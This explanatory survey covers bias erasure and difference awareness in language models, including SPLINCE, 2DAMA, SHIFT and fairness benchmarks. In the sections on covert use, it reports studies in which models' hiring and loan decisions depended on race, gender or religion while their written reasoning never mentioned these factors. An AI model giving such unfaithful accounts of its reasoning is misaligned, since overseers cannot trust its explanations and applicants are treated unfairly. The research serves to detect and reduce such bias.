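Whoever decides has to give the engineer more information than a list of groups. The table shows the minimum that each criterion requires.

| Criterion | What someone must label before erasure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The real frequency for each link, with its place, date and population, and how far the model may deviate from it |
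| Added evidence | The outcome, the facts that count as relevant, and any known bias in the records |
| Causal path | The causal graph, with each variable marked as resolving, proxy or neither, and a rule for those marked as neither |
| Moral cost | The harm of each kind of mistake in each use, and who suffers it |

LEACE needs only labels for each person's gender or race, and those labels don't distinguish warranted correlations from unwarranted ones. Bias in Bios doesn't label which biographical details are part of the job, so someone would have to add those labels before an eraser could use them.

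## Knowing a group difference and acting on it

Many texts associate women with shopping. A model that plans a couple's weekend shouldn't send the woman to the shops for that reason, but a model that checks advertisements for stereotypes has to recognise the association. So a correlation can be useful for understanding a text but improper for judging a person, whichever criterion one uses to decide what is warranted.

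An eraser that edits a model's representations for every task can't preserve this distinction. If the vectors no longer distinguish women from men, both the advertisement checker and the weekend planner lose that information. Erasure can serve both only if someone applies it selectively, for example by switching it on for one task and off for another. The alternative is to keep the information and control how the model uses it.

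### Measuring difference awareness

*Difference awareness* is a model's ability to treat or describe groups differently where the facts or stated values call for it. Most bias tests don't measure it. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike.

They also distinguish three types of test. *Descriptive* tests cover facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. *Normative* tests require a value judgement, so their designers should state the value. *Correlation* tests measure associations, for instance by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Correlation tests don't specify whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, so it is unclear what counts as a good score.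 More than half of the existing benchmarks were correlation tests.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, with 16,000 questions in total.

| Benchmark | Type | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has a larger share of a religious group |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in an American occupation |
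| Law | Descriptive | When US law permits or requires different treatment |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has a better case for asylum in the US |
| Assumptions | Normative | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether an occupation should try to recruit more of a group |
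| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid wearing, or be paid to present, part of a culture |

In one legal question, a clothing shop bans headwear at work. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab. The questions about assumptions and phrases are based on the value that a harmful statement is worse if it matches a stereotype.

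Each benchmark has 1,000 questions whose correct answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 whose correct answer doesn't. When the groups should be distinguished, let $A$ be the number of answers that pick the right group, $B$ the number that pick the wrong one and $C$ the number that pick neither. When they should be treated alike, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of answers that wrongly pick one group or the other. The two scores are

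$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware falls when the model also distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. Random guessing scores one third on both.

Neither DiffAware nor CtxtAware is very informative alone, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model has $A = 600$, $B = 100$ and $C = 300$, and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times. Its DiffAware is 60% and its CtxtAware is $600/800 = 75\%$. If a new instruction makes it mention differences less often, $A$ might fall to 300 and the wrong distinctions to 50. CtxtAware then rises to 86%, but DiffAware falls to 30%. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 100% on DiffAware but only 50% on CtxtAware.

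### What instructions to be unbiased do

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular fairness benchmarks, with at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended to have higher CtxtAware, meaning they were better at telling when a difference mattered. They didn't tend to have higher DiffAware, which measures how many of the differences that matter a model identifies.

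Three of the larger models also answered the questions when given four instructions that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias. One was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." DiffAware fell in nearly every case, especially on the normative benchmarks. Part of that fall came from the models following instructions, since one told them to answer as if they had never seen any protected characteristics. But the instructions also made some factual answers wrong. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither women nor men were.

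The exception was asylum, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions made models more willing to grant one group a claim than to deny it to both. They also tried three instructions that encouraged models to recognise differences. These raised DiffAware on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also distinguished between groups they should have treated alike.

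These experiments used prompts, not erasure. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and without the instruction the same model answers correctly about women in an occupation. The results show that a general instruction to be neutral can conflict with the facts, but they don't measure how much information erasure would destroy. Erasure could produce the same wrong answer for a different reason. If the representation of the question no longer distinguishes "women" from "men", the information about which group is meant is gone, and rewording the instruction won't restore it. Running the benchmarks before and after erasure would measure this loss directly, except in medicine, which the benchmarks don't cover.

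### Missing awareness or a habit of equal treatment?

A model with a low DiffAware score may still have the relevant information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often have it but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. They propose splitting the task in two. First, they give the model John Rawls's principles of equal liberty and of helping the least advantaged, and ask which one applies to the question. "Liberty" stands for equal treatment and "difference" for distinguishing between the groups. Then they ask for the answer.

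The two-step method was tested on the four normative benchmarks with ten models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It had the best DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark when compared with four other ways of prompting, one of which even included two solved examples from the same benchmark.

But a method can raise DiffAware just by making models pick a group more often, so the table also counts the models that were more accurate across all the questions with two steps than when they answered directly.

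| Benchmark | Models with their best DiffAware under two steps | Models more accurate with two steps than directly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Phrases | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Affirmative action | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cultural appropriation | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Much of the affirmative action result, which looks the best on DiffAware, comes from models picking a group whether or not the question called for one. With two steps, Qwen2.5-14B picked the right group in 866 of the 1,000 questions that called for one, up from 514. It also wrongly picked a group in 866 of the other 1,000, up from 222. Its accuracy fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, the score it would get by answering "neither group" every time. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%.

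#### Two failures

Zhang and colleagues describe two failures of their method. The shortcut can move from the final answer to the preliminary question, which they call *heuristic displacement*. Eight of the ten models answered "difference" to more than 96% of the affirmative action questions, although it was the right answer for only half of them. Across the four benchmarks, the answers of nine models were on average more lopsided than an 80:20 split.

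The other failure, *misaligned stage dynamics*, is that a better preliminary answer doesn't always lead to a better final one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preliminary answers with the correct ones or their opposites. On affirmative action, correct answers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's final accuracy from 51.9% to 85.9%, and wrong ones lowered it to 27.0%. But on the questions about harmful assumptions, it often made little difference whether the preliminary answer was correct. Llama-3-8B's DiffAware was 15.7% when it answered directly, 41.7% with the correct preliminary answer and 38.7% with the wrong one, so most of the gain can't have come from deciding correctly whether to distinguish between the groups.

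#### Switching off neurons

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two principles inside seven of the models. They inserted either the correct preliminary answer or its opposite and recorded which neurons changed most. Then they switched off the 100 neurons in each layer most strongly associated with the correct principle. On affirmative action, switching off the "difference" neurons reduced DiffAware by 17%. Switching off the "equal treatment" neurons reduced the share of correct answers on the equal-treatment questions by 35%. Switching off random neurons had little effect.

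When answering directly, six of the seven models had more active equal-treatment neurons than neurons of the other set on over 70% of the questions. This fits the idea that models default to equal treatment. But Zhang and colleagues found the neurons by changing a word in the prompt, and that word was still in the prompt when they switched the neurons off. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the models no longer responding to the word, regardless of what they encode about fairness.

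There is better evidence that models have unused information about groups than that they can tell when to use it. Even the evidence for unused information is weak in the case of affirmative action, where the right group is always the underrepresented minority, so a model can do well by picking the minority every time. Still, better prompts or training can bring out unused information, but not information that an eraser has removed.

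#### Training models to tell when a difference matters

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the preliminary question alone, using all eight benchmarks. Before training, Llama-3-8B classified 89% of the questions as calling for recognising a difference, when only half did. Training on explanations written by another model raised its accuracy, which went from 39.0% before training to 68.8% after a further stage of repairs. Nearly all of the gain came from equal-treatment questions, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. In the one about phrases, for example, the two halves come from different datasets, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style. But the trained model also gave suitable answers to 77.5% of 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, up from 39.8%.

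The repairs were necessary because training on explanations had made some of the model's own explanations more harmful. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics for a post as director of religious education, the original model wrongly answered no and gave a harmless reason. The newly trained model correctly answered yes, but added the prejudiced claim that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding". Pan and colleagues call this *harm drift*. They found the explanations that had become worse and trained the model on safer ones, which reduced the number of such cases by 73%.

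### The argument for deciding at the point of use

An economic argument for keeping the information predates these models. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a preference for fairness should change how one uses a prediction, not how one makes it. A college could predict applicants' success with all the available data, including race, and then set different admission thresholds for different groups. In the paper's admissions data, including race in the prediction could make the outcome more equal and more efficient.

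Applied to erasure, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a model may rely on a correlation depends on the decision, the stakes and the other evidence about the person.
2. Nobody knows all of these things when they edit a general-purpose model.
3. Information that is missing from the representation is missing for every later decision.
4. It is therefore better to keep the information and restrict its use when the decision is made.

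The colorectal cancer model supports this argument, because leaving out race made its predictions worse for Black patients. Hiring is a harder case, because setting different thresholds for men and women would make sex a factor in the decision, which American law forbids.

A model may also need information about race to avoid racial bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) compared the original Llama 3 70B with a version that its developer had trained further to behave safely. Both models had to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The original linked "black" with the negative word 64% of the time and the safety-trained version 91% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Yet when asked directly whether such links were true, the safety-trained version almost always disagreed. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and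 "white", its rate in the matching task fell to 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues think safety training taught the model to be careful about race, but that the model processed "black" in the matching task as a colour. To test this on the 8B version, they replaced its internal vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". The rate of negative matches fell from 97% to 71%. Training the model to read the two words as racial reduced the rate to 42%.

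Some of the original bias may have been about colour rather than race. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the 70B model still gave the negative match 94% of the time, and revolvers often are black. Sun and colleagues count these answers as biased because a reader could take them as racial. They didn't erase race from any model, but their experiments support the narrower point that a rule about race can only take effect if the model recognises that race is involved. Erasing race could therefore disable such a rule.

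### The risk of covert use

The argument for deciding at the point of use assumes that someone can control what the model does there. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give reasons to doubt this. They asked models to screen CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, and instructed them not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple prompts, but when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female applicants.

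The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found no mention even in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about the 63 CVs for which changing the applicant's race or gender changed the decision. Ahsan and Wallace found that Gemma-2's medical explanations did not mention race either.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for influences on models' decisions that the models don't state. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers looked for attributes that changed decisions but were cited as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Among seven models, they found unstated effects of gender and race in hiring, mostly of 3 to 5 points. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4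 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed. In many other cases the models did cite the attribute, so reading their reasoning can reveal some of these influences but can't rule out others.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with erasure. They found directions for race and gender in four open models and, while each model processed a CV, moved every vector to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If men averaged 3 along the gender direction and women 1, the edit would put everyone at 2. The difference in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network.

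The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Like other general benchmarks, MMLU is a poor test of whether the edited model can still answer questions that depend on gender. But this uncertainty matters less than it would if the erasure were permanent, because the edit applies only while the model is screening CVs. The same model can answer a question about women in nursing when the edit is switched off.

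A model can still use gender or race covertly after erasure. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) reports that after debiasing, the vectors of words such as "receptionist" and "captain" were still grouped with those of other words stereotypically associated with the same gender. An employer therefore has to compare the model's decisions on paired CVs whether or not erasure has been applied.

For hiring, the evidence favours erasing gender during the decision, since instructions failed under realistic conditions and a screening model rarely needs an applicant's gender. For factual questions and many medical ones, it favours keeping the information. Switching erasure on and off by task doesn't help when a model must use the information for one part of a task and ignore it for another. For example, a model that reads a woman's medical notes may need her sex to estimate her risk of lupus, but shouldn't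 use it to decide whether to treat her pain.

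## Methods that try to remove only the unwarranted part

Researchers have tried several ways to remove some uses of an attribute and leave the rest. One is to add a condition to linear erasure.

### SPLINCE

LEACE makes the smallest edit that hides gender from linear classifiers, whatever the vectors are for. Holstege and colleagues designed a method that also protects one chosen task. The version that Holstege and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 calls it SPLINCE, and an earlier version calls it SPLICE. Let $c$ be the covariances between the numbers in the representation and gender, and $d$ their covariances with the task label. The matrix $P$ that edits the vectors has to satisfy two conditions:

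$$Pc = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Pd = d$$

$Pc = 0$ is linear guardedness. $Pd = d$ means that every number in the representation covaries with the task label exactly as it did before. Of all the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that moves the vectors least on average:

$$P = W^{+}V\,(U^{\top}V)^{-1}\,U^{\top}W$$

As in LEACE, $W$ whitens the vectors and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The columns of $U$ span the space perpendicular to the whitened gender direction. The columns of $V$ span the whitened task direction and every direction perpendicular to both it and the whitened gender direction. The middle of the formula moves each whitened vector along the gender direction into the space spanned by $V$, whereas LEACE moves it along the same direction into the space spanned by $U$. If gender and the task are perpendicular after whitening, the two methods are identical. If they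 point the same way, no matrix can satisfy both conditions.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the gender score was $x_1$ and the job score was $y = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. LEACE turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0, x_2)$. SPLINCE slides the point sideways until it lies on the line through $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives

$$(x_1, x_2) \;\to\; (0.75\,x_2,\; x_2)$$

Suppose a later layer still computes the job score with its old weights, 0.6 and 0.8. After LEACE, the score is $0.8x_2$, and its covariance with $y$ falls from 1 to 0.64. After SPLINCE, the score is $0.45x_2 + 0.8x_2 = 1.25x_2$, and its covariance with $y$ is still 1.

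But SPLINCE only makes the surviving number, $x_2$, count for more. It recovers no information about the job, so the best linear prediction of $y$ still explains only 64% of its variance. With the old weights, the mean squared error is 0.56, up from 0.36 after LEACE. For example, the people with representations $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 2)$ both had a job score of 1. LEACE changes their scores to 0.4 and 1.6, and SPLINCE changes them to 0.625 and 2.5.

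Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted after erasure makes the same predictions with any two erasers that remove the same directions, as long as the best fit is unique and the refitting uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because each eraser's version of a vector can be computed from the other's, as $(0.75x_2, x_2)$ can from $(0, x_2)$, so a refitted classifier can always undo the difference.

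The choice of eraser can therefore matter only if the later layers stay fixed or are refitted with a penalty. In the example, a classifier needs weights of $(0, 1)$, whose squares sum to 1, to produce the score $x_2$ from LEACE's vectors. It can produce the same score from SPLINCE's vectors with weights of $(0.48, 0.64)$, whose squares sum to 0.64, so a penalty on squared weights suppresses the job score less after SPLINCE.

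### SPLINCE on biographies

Holstege and colleagues tested the method where correlation does the most damage, using versions of Bias in Bios with an artificially strong link between gender and being a professor. In the most extreme version, 90% of the men but only 10% of the women were professors. They trained BERT on each version, erased gender from its last layer and refitted the classifier with a penalty. They then tested the classifier on data in which gender and being a professor were uncorrelated.

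SPLINCE's lead over LEACE and SAL, in both overall and worst-group accuracy, grew as the link got stronger. At 90%, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance vector $d$ and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. Erasing the language of online comments while keeping whether a comment was toxic produced the same pattern. But weakening the penalty in the biography experiment removed SPLINCE's advantage, as the theorem predicts. SPLINCE therefore has no benefit over LEACE for anyone who can refit the classifier with a very weak penalty.

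When the data kept the real proportions of men and women in all 28 professions, there was hardly anything for these methods to preserve. The table shows how accurately the classifier predicted professions, and the gap between how often it was right for men and for women in the same profession.

| Eraser | Accuracy, old classifier | Gender gap, old classifier | Accuracy, refitted | Gender gap, refitted |
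|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

LEACE reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points even without refitting, and SPLINCE did no better. The 3-point loss under SAL came from a cruder edit, since refitting recovered it. For occupation, then, the problem SPLINCE solves is serious in constructed data but very small in the actual dataset, at least on average.

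### SPLINCE on pronouns

SPLINCE is better suited to language models, because people rarely want to retrain a language model's output layer after every edit. Holstege and colleagues used the professions with separate stereotypical and factual scores, in prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". They used SPLINCE to erase the stereotypical score from the last layer of three Llama models while protecting the factual one. Then they fitted a line to the log odds of "he" over "she".

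The table shows the factor by which those odds grow when a score rises from neutral to fully male. A factor of 1 means the score has no effect. The two scores were uncorrelated in the test professions.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype factor | Factual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.8 | 20.2 |
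| Llama 2 13B | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.4 |

Both methods removed nearly all of the stereotype's effect. Holstege and colleagues count the higher factual factors under SPLINCE as a success, but in both Llama 2 models these factors are well above their original values. If "preserved" means that the model responds to factual gender as it did before, LEACE did better in these two models. In the 7B model, LEACE divided the factor by 1.3, while SPLINCE multiplied it by 1.5. SPLINCE stayed closer to the original value only in Llama 3.

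The overshoot does no harm for "waiter", because "he" is the right answer and the practical difference is small. If the odds start out even, factors of 12.1, 15.7 and 24.3 give "he" 92%, 94% and 96% of the combined probability of "he" and "she". The overshoot would matter more for a word that only leans towards one gender.

The two-number example suggests why the factors overshoot. Let $x_1$ now be the stereotypical score $z$, and $y$ the factual score. Substituting $x_2 = (y - 0.6z)/0.8$ into the outputs of the old weights gives

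$$\text{LEACE: } y - 0.6z \qquad\qquad \text{SPLINCE: } 1.56y - 0.94z$$

SPLINCE exaggerates factual gender by 56%, and both methods necessarily push against the stereotype, because a score that follows $y$ can be uncorrelated with $z$ only if it subtracts some of $z$. This may also be why the stereotype factors in the table fell slightly below 1, meaning a male stereotype made "he" a little less likely.

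The same exaggeration is visible in photographs. Holstege and colleagues took face images in which smiling and wearing glasses usually went together, and used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the pixels while protecting information about glasses. The edit darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and often lightened it for people without them.

The size of the overshoot is hard to control. Editing the last three layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the last one gave a factual factor of 37.9. Editing five layers gave 15.1, almost exactly the original value, and editing nine gave 78.2. LEACE also overshot with nine layers, at 26.1.

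On WinoBias, Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE to erase whether a sentence matched the stereotype while protecting information about which of 40 professions was correct. SPLINCE improved coreference accuracy more than LEACE and SAL in two of the three Llama models, mostly on the anti-stereotypical sentences. But in Llama 2 7B, its accuracy fell as they edited more layers, perhaps because it had to protect covariances with all 40 professions at once. They acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the vectors, because it prioritizes preserving the protected covariance over keeping the edit small, and that they have no theory of when this is worthwhile.

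### 2DAMA: editing the weights

SPLINCE edits vectors while the model runs, whereas 2DAMA, by Limisiewicz and colleagues, makes a single permanent change to the model's weights. It edits feed-forward layers, which transform each word's vector separately, and leaves the lower layers unchanged.

For each layer, the method runs prompts about professions such as "salesperson", records what goes into the layer, and works out which output from the layer would make the model most likely to say "he" or "she". LEACE then finds the part of the layer's output that correlates with those gendered outputs, and the method changes the weights so that the layer no longer produces it. To protect factual gender, the method runs the same prompts with 13 pairs such as king/queen and chairman/chairwoman. It spares a direction in the layer's output if the direction's covariance with stereotypes is less than $t$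 times its covariance with factual gender. With $t = 0.05$, the usual setting, it spares very few directions.

Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing stereotypes can leave factual gender intact, but only if the two already occupy orthogonal directions and are independent given the representation. They consider this unlikely in a real model. In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread over many. 2DAMA erased between 304 and 782 directions in each edited layer and spared 12 to 22. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

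The next table uses the coefficients from the earlier experiment to show how much factual and stereotypical gender each affected the choice of pronoun. The last column divides the factual effect by the stereotypical one, so a more selective edit gives a higher number.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype effect | Factual effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE only | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.4 |
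| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | LEACE only | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE only | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.5 |

2DAMA kept more factual gender than LEACE alone in all three models, but it also kept more of the stereotype. The ratio of factual gender to stereotype barely improved in the two Llama 2 models and got worse in Llama 3. Most of the apparent protection therefore comes from erasing less overall, which doesn't require 2DAMA. Even with 2DAMA, the factual effect fell by 36% to 40% in all three models.

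Llama 2 13B lost little general ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 19.7 to 19.9, and its accuracy on two sets of school science questions fell by 0.7 and 1.4 points. Llama 3's accuracy on the same questions fell by 2.0 and 3.6 points.

The results are more encouraging on the WinoMT translation test with a model based on Llama 2 13B. For this test, Limisiewicz and colleagues also tried $t = 1$, which spares every direction that covaries more with factual gender than with stereotypes. The stereotype advantage in the table is how much better the model does on stereotypical roles than on unusual ones.

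| Language | Edit | Stereotype advantage | Score for men minus score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| German | LEACE only | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| German | 2DAMA, $t = 0.05$ | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| German | 2DAMA, $t = 1$ | 22.1 | −10.1 |
| Czech | None | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Czech | LEACE only | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, $t = 0.05$ | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, $t = 1$ | 22.4 | 7.2 |

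In German, 2DAMA with $t = 0.05$ avoided the extra errors on women that LEACE alone had caused, and it reduced stereotyping by only 2 points less. With $t = 1$, the model now did 10 points better on women than on men. In Czech, the gap between men and women was smaller with $t = 1$ than with $t = 0.05$, but still more than three times as wide as in the unedited model. The best threshold therefore differs between languages and has to be found by testing. Overall translation quality from English fell by about one point out of 100 on COMET, an automatic score.

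The protection also didn't carry over to Russian, which the edit hadn't covered. When Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the model with English, German and Czech prompts together, in Russian its stereotype advantage fell from 10.2 points to 1.3, but its gap between men and women grew from 25.7 to 33.4.

### SHIFT: choosing latents by hand

Another method uses sparse autoencoders. If each latent stands for one concept, a person can look at what it responds to and decide whether the task needs it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure SHIFT and tests it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

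A classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the job perfectly in this data, so the labels don't indicate whether the classifier should learn gender or job. It was then tested on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

SHIFT has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's correct answers, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 latents.
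2. Read the words and passages that activate each one, and the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Delete the latents that have nothing to do with the task. Marks and colleagues deleted 55.
4. Refit the classifier on the original training data.

One of the deleted latents responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. A retained latent responded to "nurse" and "RN", the abbreviation for registered nurse.

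In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, where "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female. On this test set, a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
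| SHIFT and refitting | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Similarity to 20 job words | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy rose after the deletion because the original classifier had mostly learned gender, which doesn't help on a balanced test set. Comparison with the classifier trained on balanced data is a better measure of collateral loss. SHIFT's accuracy was 4.5 points lower than that classifier's, and refitting closed the gap completely. Refitting could have brought gender back, because gender still predicted the label in the training data. But agreement with gender fell slightly, so the vectors must have retained little usable information about it.

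Deleting neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which ones to delete. They couldn't choose by interpreting the neurons, because almost none made sense to them. Other machine learning researchers gave the latents in this classifier an average interpretability rating of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the neurons.

This is the best result for any selective method, but the task was easy. Professors and nurses do very different work, so words about research and patients rarely overlap. A latent for "women's health" in a classifier of surgeons would be much harder to judge. The autoencoders also miss between 1% and 15% of each vector's variance, and nobody can inspect what they miss.

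### When one latent carries both kinds of information

With SHIFT, a person can only delete or keep each latent. This works badly when a latent mixes the attribute with useful knowledge, as the race latent in Gemma-2 did with pregnancy complications and gunshot wounds. The person must then either lose useful knowledge or leave the bias in place.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) measured this damage on photographs of faces. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on image vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They then chose the 16 latents that differed most between men and women, removed gender in several ways, and checked whether a classifier could still recognise hair colour.

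The hair colour score is the probability that a random matching image ranks above a random non-matching one, for the group where this probability is lowest. Random guessing would score 0.5. Gender skew is how much the mix of men and women in the top search results differs from the mix in the whole collection.

| Edit | Hair colour, worst group | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.114 |
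| Switch off the 16 latents | 0.528 | 0.061 |
| Remove all 16 detector directions | 0.629 | 0.035 |
| Remove one combined direction | 0.752 | 0.079 |

Switching off the latents reduced the accuracy of hair-colour predictions almost to chance in the worst-performing group. Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the latents stand for something like "human and male" and "human and female", rather than just "male" and "female", so deleting them also deletes human features such as hair.

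Their remedy, Select-and-Project, combines detector directions to isolate gender. The autoencoder uses each latent's detector direction to measure how active that latent should be. Suppose the detector for "human and male" is $(1, 1)$ and the one for "human and female" is $(1, -1)$, where the first number represents human features and the second represents gender. Removing both directions erases the human features along with gender. The difference between the two directions, $(0, 2)$, contains only gender, so removing it leaves the human features intact. With 16 latents, a classifier trained to predict gender supplies the weights for combining the detectors.

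Removing the combined direction preserved hair colour almost perfectly but reduced the gender skew by only 30%, compared with 69% for removing all 16 directions. Part of the larger reduction therefore involved losing other information about the face.

Subtraction preserves only what the male and female latents have in common. If the male latents responded to short hair and the female ones to long hair, hair length would be part of the difference, and the edit would remove it along with gender. Linear erasers have the same problem with nursing and "she". Select-and-Project can separate facts that happen to share a latent, but it cannot preserve a fact that really differs between men and women.

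### Erasing race and gender from a hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks used autoencoder latents only in a side experiment, not in the hiring edit that kept differences in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points. The experiment tested whether active race and gender latents could predict which models would become biased under realistic prompts. The results were suggestive but came from too few models to be conclusive.

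They used invented decision scenarios to find the race and gender directions, then applied those directions to real CVs. Subtracting the whole component along each direction, as the basic eraser does, left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the component to the midpoint between the groups avoided this. The table shows MMLU scores and the share of applicants each model would interview under realistic prompts.

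| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't account for all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. The largest average gap they report between two groups is 12 points. Even if this model had gaps of that size for both race and gender, and the edit lifted everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would rise by only 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general, which fits its larger loss on MMLU. In simple prompts, where the models had shown little bias, no interview rate changed by more than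 1.8 points.

The experiment can't show whether the edited models choose better or worse candidates, because the CVs aren't labelled with correct answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that an edited model may still contain the information that people associate nursing with women, since they tried to change only its decisions, but they didn't test this.

### Someone has to name what to keep

Each of these methods depends on someone deciding what matters. SPLINCE needs a label for the protected task, 2DAMA needs pairs such as king and queen, and SHIFT needs someone who can tell which latents are about the job. Karvonen and Marks instead specified a situation, since their edit is meant only for screening applicants. Select-and-Project was not set up to protect hair colour, but hair colour is the only thing Bărbălau and colleagues checked.

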